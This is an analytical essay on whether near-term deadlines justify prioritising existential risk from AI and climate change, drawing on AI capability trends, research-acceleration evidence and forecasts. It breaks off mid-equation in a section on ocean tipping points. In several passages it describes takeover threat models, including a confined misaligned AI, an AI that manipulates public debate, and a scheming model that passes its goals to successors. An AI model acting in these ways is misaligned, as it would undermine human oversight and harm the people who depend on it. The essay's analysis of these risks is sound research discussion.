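# Do near-term deadlines justify putting existential risk before other goals?

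## The argument from a deadline, and what counts as one

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. An existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe, or something that could cause one, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an artificial intelligence that people can no longer control. Some people argue that the chance to prevent such a catastrophe from advanced AI or climate change will be mostly gone by a certain date, and that humanity should therefore put this risk ahead of its other goals, such as health, growth, justice, knowledge and animal welfare.

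Existential risks include more than extinction, but not every disaster counts. *Existential Risks*, an early paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, includes outcomes that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. He gives the example of a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years, which would not qualify because humanity could eventually recover from it. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which argues that such risks are the defining challenge of the present, divides the catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and inescapable dystopia.

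### Five premises

The abstract of Ord's book holds nearly the whole argument in a few lines. Humanity could survive for billions of years, which is enough time to end disease, poverty and injustice. Since the invention of nuclear weapons it has faced dangers from which it could never come back. Unless people act fast to reach safety, "it will soon be too late". Spelled out, the reasoning has five premises:

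1. There is a date after which people can hardly lower the risk any more.
2. That date is near.
3. Surviving the danger is worth far more than progress on other goals.
4. Effort before the date changes the outcome.
5. Other goals can wait until after the date, or lose their value if the catastrophe happens.

Dropping each of the five in turn shows why the argument needs them all. Suppose the date exists but is two hundred years away. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, points out that money invested at a real return of 5 per cent a year would have grown 17,000-fold by then. Unless the present offered unusually good opportunities, someone who cares about the long run would have a reason to save now and let a later generation spend, so a distant deadline is, if anything, a reason not to hurry.

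The argument also assumes that people can do something about the danger. If nothing anyone does makes a difference, then, as MacAskill observes, even a great and close danger is of historical interest and has no bearing on what people ought to do. This premise is the easiest to forget, because a high estimate of risk by itself feels like a reason to act.

The third premise is needed because many opportunities disappear permanently without giving us reason to hurry. Ord's example is the expansion of the universe, which puts entire galaxies permanently beyond humanity's reach every year. The yearly loss is about one part in five billion of what is reachable, and in *The Precipice* Ord takes that relative loss to be the one that matters. A loss that small gives almost no reason to rush toward intergalactic travel, even though it is irreversible and has a date.

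The fifth premise joins two different claims with an "or". The first is that some goals can wait, as a proof of a theorem is still valid if it comes ten years late. The second is that other goals lose their value, as a fifty-year programme to end poverty will have done only part of its good if civilisation ends in year twelve. Neither claim obviously covers saving a child who will otherwise die of malaria next year. That goal has a deadline too, since no later success can bring the child back.

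### Four conclusions

People who accept all five premises can still mean very different things by "putting existential risk first". Suppose a foundation gives away $100 million a year, including $10 million to reduce existential risk, and then receives another $20 million a year to give. If it kept its old proportions, it would spend $12 million on the risk. The figures below are invented, only to show how much the possible conclusions differ.

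| Conclusion, from weakest to strongest | What the foundation does | Spending on the risk, out of $120 million |
|---|---|---|
| The date breaks ties | Prefers the risk only where two grants look equally good | About $12 million |
| The date earns the risk a larger share | Raises the proportion somewhat | $15 million |
| The date earns the risk most new resources | Leaves old programmes alone, and gives the risk $15 million of the new $20 million | $25 million |
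| The date earns the risk everything | Closes every other programme | $120 million |

Each row of the table needs much stronger evidence than the one above it. Breaking a tie requires only that the premises seem fairly plausible. Justifying the last row requires believing that no dollar spent elsewhere does as much good as the last dollar spent on the risk, even after all the promising projects on the risk are funded. Economists call the good done by the next unit of resources the marginal return, and it usually falls as spending grows.

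A lot of disagreement about existential risk comes from people arguing about different rows. A critic refutes the claim that humanity should drop everything, and a defender replies with reasons for a larger share. Ord's own position is nearer the middle than his urgent abstract suggests. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he said that a more mature humanity would devote as much time and talent to governing future technologies as it now devotes to developing them. That would be an enormous increase, but it is still a claim about a share. Ord also founded Giving What We Can, a society that grew out of his work on global poverty and health and whose members pledge money to effective charities.

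### Parfit's centuries and Ord's order of tasks

The idea that humanity lives at a decisive moment owes much to the philosopher Derek Parfit, and MacAskill collects his statements of it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit wrote that the next few centuries "will be the most important in human history". In *On What Matters* (2011), he called the present "the hinge of history" and said that if humanity acts wisely over the next few centuries, it will survive its most dangerous and decisive period. In a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, he went further, saying that if there are no other intelligent beings, this may be the critical period in the history of the universe, because people alive now could end a civilisation that would otherwise spread across the galaxy.

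MacAskill notes that Parfit asserts all this in his books without arguing for it. The talk does contain one argument, that a single disaster, such as a very large asteroid, could wipe out a species that lives on one planet, and that the danger becomes less critical once people have spread beyond it. MacAskill thinks the present is quite unlikely to be the most influential time ever, which he defines strictly as the time when a unit of resources, spent directly, does the most expected good.

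Regardless of that dispute, "the next few centuries" is a weak deadline, because three hundred years is long enough for almost any treaty or research programme, even one that starts a generation from now. Parfit supports the third premise, that getting through this period has great value. He also gives an early version of what writers now call the time of perils, the hypothesis that existential risk is high now and will later fall permanently to a very low level. He offers very little support for the second premise, that the date is near. Ord uses a similar timescale. He opens *The Precipice* with humanity facing its test "over the next few centuries", which fits poorly with the "soon" in the abstract. The much shorter dates in current debate come mostly from forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive.

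Ord also put humanity's tasks in order, in passages collected in *What is existential security*, a post on the effective altruism movement's online forum. He says humanity should first reach existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". Next comes what he calls the Long Reflection, when people work out what to do with the future they have secured. Achieving humanity's potential comes last. Reaching existential security involves both getting out of immediate danger and building lasting safeguards. Ord compares these to fighting the latest fire and making sure fire never again poses a serious threat, and says people can work on both at once.

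This order gives some support to the fifth premise. If nobody yet knows what the best future looks like, it makes sense to keep the options open and decide later. But Ord postpones only questions about the ultimate use of humanity's potential, and we can decide whether to treat a sick child without a Long Reflection. The order also sets no dates, so one can agree that safety comes before reflection without knowing whether humanity must achieve safety by 2040 or by 2400.

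### The event and the last chance to prevent it

An argument from a deadline has to distinguish two dates. The *event date* is when the dangerous event happens. The *deadline* is the last date on which a given action would still appreciably lower the risk. The gap between them depends largely on the action's *lead time*, which is how long it takes to have its effect once started.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, wrote *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) because this distinction kept coming up in conversations about careers. If AI is going to take over soon, a career plan that needs many years to produce results is a bad idea. People tended to judge "soon" by the day on which one or more AIs would be in firm political control of the world. Kokotajlo argued that they should instead use the point of no return, the day on which those who work on AI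 risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. This could come years before anyone deploys a superhuman system.

He gives three examples. In the first, a developer has a superhuman AI that is still confined, nobody knows how to align it (give it aims compatible with human ones), and other groups will soon build their own, before anyone can convince them of the danger. It is already too late, even though conquering the world might take years more. In the second, many weaker systems have spread through the economy. Their capabilities improve faster than safety techniques do, and so much money depends on them that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the third, AI is good at almost nothing except persuasion, and it has made public debate so factional that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously.

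The three cases involve different obstacles. In the first, persuading the other developers takes longer than the time left. In the second, the remedy still exists, but each year of profit has made it harder to apply. In the third, the people who would have to act can no longer reason clearly about whether to act. The third is also the most doubtful as a point of no return, since factional publics sometimes calm down, and a very bad decade isn't a permanent loss. Kokotajlo offers the three as illustrations of how the chance to act could pass early, and he doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

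He also allows that influence may be lost gradually over several years, and that the loss may already have begun. This makes any single deadline partly a matter of choice. Suppose an action would cut the risk by five percentage points if people began it today, by three points if they began in 2030, and by one point if they began in 2034. Whether the deadline is 2030 or 2034 depends on whether one percentage point counts as appreciable, and for a catastrophe on this scale many people would say it does.

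Even the date of the catastrophe itself depends on how the term is defined. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the possible definitions and finds it unsettled whether to define the term by actual outcomes or by the prospects at the time. The catastrophe in Kokotajlo's first example lies years ahead if defined by outcomes, but if defined by prospects it could already have happened while the AI was still confined, because the hope of a good future had gone. The deadline for persuading the other developers is the same under either definition, which is a good reason to plan by deadlines.

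Climate change shows most clearly how long before the damage a deadline can fall. Kokotajlo quotes Ord as saying that its effects are very delayed, so people should focus on "the time when you can do something about it". The delay matters most where there is a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a system changes by its own dynamics and does not readily return. Suppose warming pushes an ice sheet over its threshold in 2050, and the ice then melts until 2300. The deadline should be counted back from 2050, even though nobody on the coast would notice anything special then. If it takes twenty years to cut emissions far enough, the deadline is 2030, which is 270 years before the damage is complete.

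But a tipping point can have a real deadline without being an existential catastrophe. Ord told Fitch that he finds it difficult to imagine even very severe climate change destroying humanity. He was at most "maybe 99 percent" confident that people would survive it, and he thought that climate change adds more to existential risk by worsening other dangers than through its direct effects. So for climate change, the first premise may hold more firmly than the third.

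### Risks with no deadline

Some existential risks have no deadline at all. Bostrom drew the relevant distinction in his book *Superintelligence*. A *state risk* comes from being in a certain condition, and it accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. A *transition risk* comes once, with a change from one condition to another. (Bostrom's own term for the second was "step risk", and "transition risk" is Ord's, as *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* records.)

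Asteroids are the standard example of a state risk. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* notes that if nobody can deflect them, the chance that an asteroid of a given size hits the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one hits by 2029. With a constant risk *r* per year, the probability of getting through *T* years is (1 − *r*)^*T*, which falls steadily as *T* grows, without a sudden drop.

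*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) reports that Ord estimates the risk over a century at about 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks together and about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. If a protective measure would remove the whole nuclear risk, each ten-year delay adds roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. That is a reason to start early. But unless the war happens, there is no year after which the work stops being worth doing, so the first premise has nothing to refer to.

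AI is the usual example of a transition risk, and Ord's estimate for it is far larger, about 1 in 10 this century. On this view, the danger spikes when someone builds the first superintelligent system. Afterwards, either the catastrophe has happened or the system is safe and can help remove the other risks. Safety work has to be ready before the spike, so it has a real deadline.

The two categories overlap, however. If astronomers discovered that an asteroid would hit in 2038, a vague hazard would become an event with a date, and if a deflection mission took ten years, the deadline for starting it would be 2028. So a risk is a state risk partly because we don't know when the event will come. Climate change is also hard to classify. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* lists it beside nuclear war as a risk that builds up each year, which seems right for the general strain of living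 on a hotter planet but wrong for a tipping point, which a system crosses once.

The date of a transition is also partly up to people. The same paper criticizes most earlier research for treating the arrival of superintelligence as fixed and inevitable. Unlike an asteroid impact, an AI system can be postponed by companies and governments. Postponing it moves back all the deadlines for making it safe, but state risks keep accumulating in the meantime.

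This makes "urgent" a confusing word. In a question to Ord, Fitch described state risks as ones to meet as fast as possible and transition risks as ones to manage as sustainably as possible. On that reading, speed is most clearly right for risks that have no deadline, and slowing down may be the best response to those that do.

Speed may even mean more economic growth, which is one of the other goals. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model a civilisation whose technologies are dangerous at each level of development. Faster progress across the board shortens the time spent at each level and makes people rich enough to sacrifice more for safety. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) stress that standing still is not safe once any risky technology exists, and find that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high.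 They make an exception for extreme policy failures and for cases where acceleration itself adds to the danger, which are often the cases people worry about with AI. But for ordinary risks that accumulate over time, their result undermines the idea that growth and safety must compete for resources.

### Counting back from the event

Where a risk does have an event date, the deadline for an action follows by subtraction:

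deadline = event date − lead time

If the event comes in 2038, work on a treaty that takes eight years to negotiate and put into force must start by 2030. Work on a technical fix that takes two years must start by 2036. Someone who plans to train as a researcher and needs fifteen years to do important work should have begun in 2023. None of these numbers is a forecast, and if the event came in 2045 instead, every deadline would fall seven years later.

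So one risk has many deadlines, and "the date after which it is too late" is ambiguous. Strictly, it should mean the last deadline, 2036, after which no action on the list would help. But suppose the treaty, with its 2030 deadline, would cut the risk by six percentage points, and the technical fix, with its 2036 deadline, by only one. Most of the possible reduction would then be lost after 2030, so 2030 is the date that matters. If the two figures were swapped, the date that matters would be 2036.

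It also follows that a near event is not automatically a reason to spend everything now. If the technical fix really needs just two years, its funders could in principle put their money into malaria until 2036. The pressure to begin immediately comes from the slow actions, such as building institutions, negotiating treaties and training people. (In practice a two-year fix usually rests on a decade of earlier research, which has a lead time of its own and therefore an earlier deadline.)

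Deadlines also differ between people and institutions. To prepare for the same event, a parliament that needs four years to pass a law must start much earlier than a laboratory that can change its own training methods in a month. MacAskill's related point about influence is that even if the present offers extraordinary opportunities to safeguard the future, a farmer in a rural part of the Central African Republic has no access to them.

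The lead time may be the hardest quantity to estimate, because it changes as the event approaches, and informed people disagree about whether it grows or shrinks. In Kokotajlo's second example, opposition to a slowdown hardens as profits grow, so each year of waiting makes a slowdown harder to get. Ord expects something closer to the opposite. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of his views, reports that he thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because nearer the threshold people could see the danger in what existing systems can already do, whereas now they have to extrapolate. His reasoning depends on gradual progress, since a sudden jump would leave little time to see the danger, and the same summary warns that a sharp acceleration would increase the pressure to race.

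The deadline for starting a treaty depends on how long the treaty will take as well as when the event will happen. If the event happens in 2038 and the treaty takes eight years, the deadline is 2030. If opposition hardens so that any treaty begun after 2027 takes twelve years, the deadline is 2027, because talks that open in 2028 finish in 2040. If instead the danger becomes so plain that a treaty begun in 2034 takes only four years, negotiators can start as late as 2034. These deadlines span seven years, although all three assume the event happens in 2038.

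## What the evidence says about dates for advanced AI

Planning back from the arrival of advanced AI requires a date, which has to come from a forecast. Such forecasts, called AI timelines, are probability distributions over when AI of a stated capability will arrive. The most important capability here is transformative AI, which would change the world on the scale of a new era, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Nobody can measure how far away that is, but researchers can measure how well current systems do on tests and how much of their own work AI developers hand over to AI, and they can ask informed people what they expect.

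### The length of task an AI can finish

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success. The length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. A two-hour horizon means that the AI has about an even chance of succeeding at tasks that take a person two hours, not that the AI works for two hours.

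*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put the horizon of the best models of the time at around 110 minutes. It found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. More recent estimates of the doubling time are nearer four months. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that in May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which reached the top of the measurable range at roughly 16 hours.

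That number comes with a warning from METR, whose results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it solves, and the best models now solve some of the hardest. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

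The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated 14 models, and the new values mostly fell inside the old confidence intervals, though those intervals are wide. METR's page still lists a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, while Lee gives 3 hours.

Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Current models passed the easy stretch some time ago, so his result doesn't diminish their recent progress,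 but it does make the long-run average a poor guide to how quickly the next doublings will come.

Unlike most work, the tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that they are so contrived, and the human sample so small and biased, that the trend is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in areas as different as self-driving and computer use. But the absolute horizons differed, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

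METR's newest results, published on 20 November 2026, cover public models' performance on work relevant to AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

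### Turning a trend into a date

Suppose someone treats a 50 per cent horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, as the important threshold. Reaching it from 16 hours takes about 3.4 doublings. Counting from May 2026, that is about fourteen months if each doubling takes four months, or almost two years if each takes seven.

The choice of reliability matters just as much. At 80 per cent reliability, Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was about 3.1 hours, and 167 hours is then 5.8 doublings away. (Some readings of the chart put it nearer 4 hours, which brings the dates forward by a month or three.)

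| Starting point, May 2026 | Doublings needed | Date at four months each | Date at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, at 50% reliability | 3.4 | Mid-2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 3.1 hours, at 80% reliability | 5.8 | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2029 |

One model on one set of tasks therefore gives dates more than two years apart, even assuming the trend continues. The dates also depend on choosing a month as the threshold. A working year of 2,000 hours would take another 3.6 doublings, which would push the latest date in the table to late 2031. As Ord says in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, nobody knows which horizon corresponds to human-level AI, even if the trend continues perfectly. AI may have one or ten more layers of ability to master after the current tests.

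A second measure of the speed of AI progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one number. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article on OpenAI's latest figures, reports that Epoch estimates progress at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's own version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

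Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that the index has risen about five points with each doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months if the index rises 14 points a year, and every 3.7 months if it rises 16.4 points a year. These figures favour the left-hand column of the table. But the index has the same weakness as the tests it combines, and no score on it marks the arrival of transformative AI.

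### AI that does AI research

More direct evidence comes from inside AI companies. If AI can do the work of improving AI, each generation would help build the next, and progress could be faster than the past trend. This feedback is called recursive self-improvement.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for those that would take four to eight. Success varied widely by type of work: agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The company's researchers still credit people with most of the key ideas behind its recent models.

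These figures support both sides. OpenAI's agents finished four-to-eight-hour tasks more often in October than they had finished two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could finish at that modest success rate had at least doubled in seven months. But a 46 per cent success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks is much lower than METR's figure of 16 hours would suggest. METR anticipated such a gap, because its human testers lack background knowledge of each task and take longer than an insider would.

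Working from the companies' own data, Naam estimates that AI reaches 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolated benchmarks give figures 33 and 41 times higher, respectively, and he thinks this gap refutes the fast forecasts. A constant gap of 33 times would delay the forecast dates by about twenty months, since it equals five doublings at the faster rate of one every four months. A widening gap would delay them further, and Naam claims the gap is widening because the length of task OpenAI's AI can complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

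That series is short, and OpenAI warned that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the agents improved. If the tasks got harder, the success rates would understate the progress. Still, Naam is measuring actual research, which the argument about self-improvement depends on.

The strongest evidence on the other side concerns Anthropic. METR staff worked inside the company from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The estimated speed-up on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index was 1.9 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and reports that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train the models as the cause. METR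 guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. He may be right, but the redactions leave the public with very little evidence to test METR's judgement against.

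The parts of METR's analysis that it could publish are also uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also acknowledges that the index covers easily checked tasks and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, either of which would exaggerate the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

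### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment, draws the most alarming conclusion from it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than two. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Compute is growing no faster than before, so the methods have to make up the difference. If each normally contributes half of the growth, for example, the methods must improve three times as fast to double the total.
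2. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute is fixed, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour. Over the plausible range, Cotra gets a factor of 4 to 9.
3. Researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner, so the boost has to keep growing just to hold the faster pace. That brings her to a rough figure of 10 today.

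As models improve, the boost should grow again. If the acceleration compounds in this way, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

Cotra notes that her factor of 10 is close to the result of informal polls of Anthropic's staff, who say the best internal model makes them about 12 times as productive. This adds little support for her estimate, because people are bad at judging how much slower they would have been without a tool. METR called the polls very weak evidence, and METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

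The compounding could fail in several places. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and no amount of code can replace that work, then infinitely fast coding at most doubles their output. This kind of bottleneck is central to discussion of an analysis by Kwa, another METR researcher. Ord says AI research also involves choosing which experiments to run, noticing the important conceptual problems and inventing new architectures, and that current systems haven't demonstrated those abilities. Even if they acquired them, rising complexity might make progress level off. He thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely but credible.

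One experiment bears on this directly. METR gave six models the task of shortening the training time of a small language model, a public contest in which volunteers had already cut it from about 45 minutes to under two. Each run could cost up to $10,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that two of the older models made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent. By METR's very uncertain estimate, a person achieves a 1 per cent gain for about $2,500. So on a task very close to real AI research, the models could beat people only when the budget was small. (The models inside Anthropic during METR's visit were newer, and the contest was already highly optimised when the AI systems joined.)

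In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new methods and adapt to them. Their argument is mostly about what happens after a capability exists. Even if they are right about hospitals and law firms, this leaves open how fast an AI company can improve its own models, since the company can use them without anyone else's permission.

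### What forecasters expect

Surveys and individual forecasts combine all this evidence with judgement. Their most consistent feature is a wide range of possible dates. Ord collects many of them in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. In the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The expected wait shrank by about 30 per cent in one year, but the combined 80 per cent interval still ran from years to centuries. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average predicted wait for human-level AI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over a five-year period, so the predicted date became about forty years earlier.

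A survey like this measures opinion. Presenting a paper at an AI conference doesn't show that someone forecasts well, and researchers who follow the same news can all be wrong in the same direction.

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast shows how much a single year leaves out. He leads the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, and many people treat him as the leading voice for early dates. Earlier in 2026 he estimated when AI will match or beat the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance that such AI would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and he gave an 80 per cent chance that it would arrive between 2027 and some time after 2050.

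Ord translates Kokotajlo's distribution for the arrival of advanced AI into American presidential terms, giving a 28 per cent chance for the current term, 35 per cent for the next, 13 per cent for the one after that, and 24 per cent for later. Summarising the forecast as "2030" would be accurate but would leave out nearly all of this information.

Forecasters also disagree about what they are forecasting, as their central dates show:

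| Forecaster | What has to exist | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland (AI Futures Project), November 2026 | AI that can take over AI research | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, earlier in 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns on the job as a person does, in any white-collar work | 2032 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and doubles the rate of progress | 2038 |
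| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | AI that fully automates remote work | 2045 |

Some of the eighteen years between top and bottom come from real disagreement about speed, and some from the middle column. Lifland and Ord could both be right, if AI took over AI research in 2027 and then needed eleven years to do what Ord describes. (Lifland would not expect so long a gap.)

Lifland's date is also new. He expected a superhuman AI researcher around 2030 until METR's report on Anthropic came out. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the whole AI Futures team now thinks such a system will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. METR's report is therefore the main reason for the newest and earliest dates, and its best evidence is secret.

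### How earlier forecasts have fared

Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of AI developments to 2026 held up well. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a contributor to his later scenario, *AI 2027*, judges the forecast basically reasonable, with some errors, such as a wave of AI propaganda that never came. In the later scenario, published in April 2025, coding agents substantially speed up AI research in 2027, and superintelligence follows by early 2028.

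The dates moved later in December 2025, when the team released a new model that gave more weight to physical limits such as power and chip supply. Isshiki's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* gives the model's central dates as May 2031 for AI that writes software almost autonomously and July 2034 for superintelligence. In February 2026 the team graded its scenario and found that progress was about two-thirds as fast as expected, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Nine months later, the team expected that in 2027 AI would take over all AI research, a harder task than autonomous coding.

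In less than a year, the team's central date went from 2031 for an easier milestone to 2027 for a harder one. The team deserves credit for publishing its numbers and changing them when the evidence changed. But a plan based on the December dates would have had at least four years to run, compared with one year for a plan based on the November dates.

Other forecasters have missed in both directions. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reviewed arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon on METR's tasks by then. The best models had reached only two or three hours, and Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress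 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic was near 2.

Cotra underestimated the pace of AI progress. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50 per cent time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours. By May, METR's estimate for the leading model had already passed 15 hours. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) had conceded that her forecasts for software looked much too conservative, though she didn't take the exact horizons literally.

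These misses don't show a consistent bias that anyone could correct for in the next forecast. Someone who had added a few years because the predictions of 2025 were too fast would have made the errors of 2026 worse.

### From a capability to a deadline

Almost all the evidence so far is about when AI will be able to do something, but the argument from a deadline depends on the last date on which an action would still help. To work out that date, a planner also has to estimate whether and when somebody will use the capability and whether that use will create a chance of catastrophe, then subtract the lead time of each action. METR's horizons, the Epoch index and the expert surveys bear on when the capability will exist. There is much less evidence about the other steps.

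Advanced AI could take a long time to come into wide use after it is built. Malcolm Murray, a co-author of the *International AI Safety Report*, says in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* that the enormous inertia of the real world will delay a complete transformation of society. Ord compares a newly built superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate who still lacks experience, relationships and trust. He estimates that it would take between six months and twenty years to match a senior professional, depending on the job.

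But an AI system may be dangerous before the wider economy adopts it. Anthropic's researchers were already using the unreleased models behind its speed-up. If the danger comes from AI that helps to design its own successors, as in Ord's example of a scheming model that passes its aims on to the next generation, the time between capability and use is close to zero. The same applies to Kokotajlo's earlier example of a confined system that arrives too late for anyone to persuade the other developers. Slow adoption therefore gives people more time to deal with mass unemployment than with these dangers.

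Even people who expect the capability very soon give a different forecast for the point of no return. Mowshowitz thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is not far below 50 per cent, but he calls passing the point of no return that year realistic but unlikely. Lifland is very worried that humanity might lose control within 3 to 12 months. These views are hard to compare, partly because people use "losing control" for anything from gradual disempowerment to extinction.

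The uncertainty about these later steps can be larger than the uncertainty about the capability. For example, a safety programme might need five years to take effect. If AI becomes dangerous only once it has the competence of a senior professional, and both Kokotajlo's median of 2030 and Ord's range for the lag are right, the danger arrives between mid-2030 and 2050, and the deadline for starting the programme falls between mid-2025 and 2045. If AI is dangerous as soon as it can take over AI research, and that happens in 2027, the deadline passed in 2022, and only actions that take effect within about a year can still help.

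## What the evidence says about dates for climate tipping points

Although scientists understand the climate much better than anyone understands the future of AI, climate tipping points are no easier to date. Researchers know a good deal about what would push an ice sheet or an ocean current over its threshold, but very little about what year that would happen.

### How an ocean current can tip

Researchers have tried harder to date the tipping point of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) than any other climate tipping point. The AMOC carries warm, salty water north through the upper Atlantic. According to *Connecting complex and simplified models of tipping elements*, this water cools on the way until it is dense enough to sink. It then flows back south at depth.

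Salt makes water denser, so the current delivers part of what it needs to keep sinking. This salt feedback can also work in reverse:

1. As the planet warms, melting ice and extra rain add fresh water to the northern Atlantic.
2. The surface water becomes less salty and therefore lighter, so less of it sinks.
3. The weaker current brings less salt from the south.
4. The surface becomes fresher still, which weakens the current again.

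After a small push, the current settles at a slightly weaker flow, but after a large enough one, the loop continues on its own until the circulation stops.

The oceanographer Henry Stommel showed in 1961 that a very simple model of the ocean behaves this way. In a stripped-down version, the temperature difference between north and south drives the current with a strength of 1. The difference in saltiness, *s*, pulls against it, so the flow is 1 − *s*. The flow also flushes fresh water away, and the system is steady when it flushes out exactly as much as arrives. If *f* is the fresh water arriving, that means:

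*f* = *s* × |1 − *s*|

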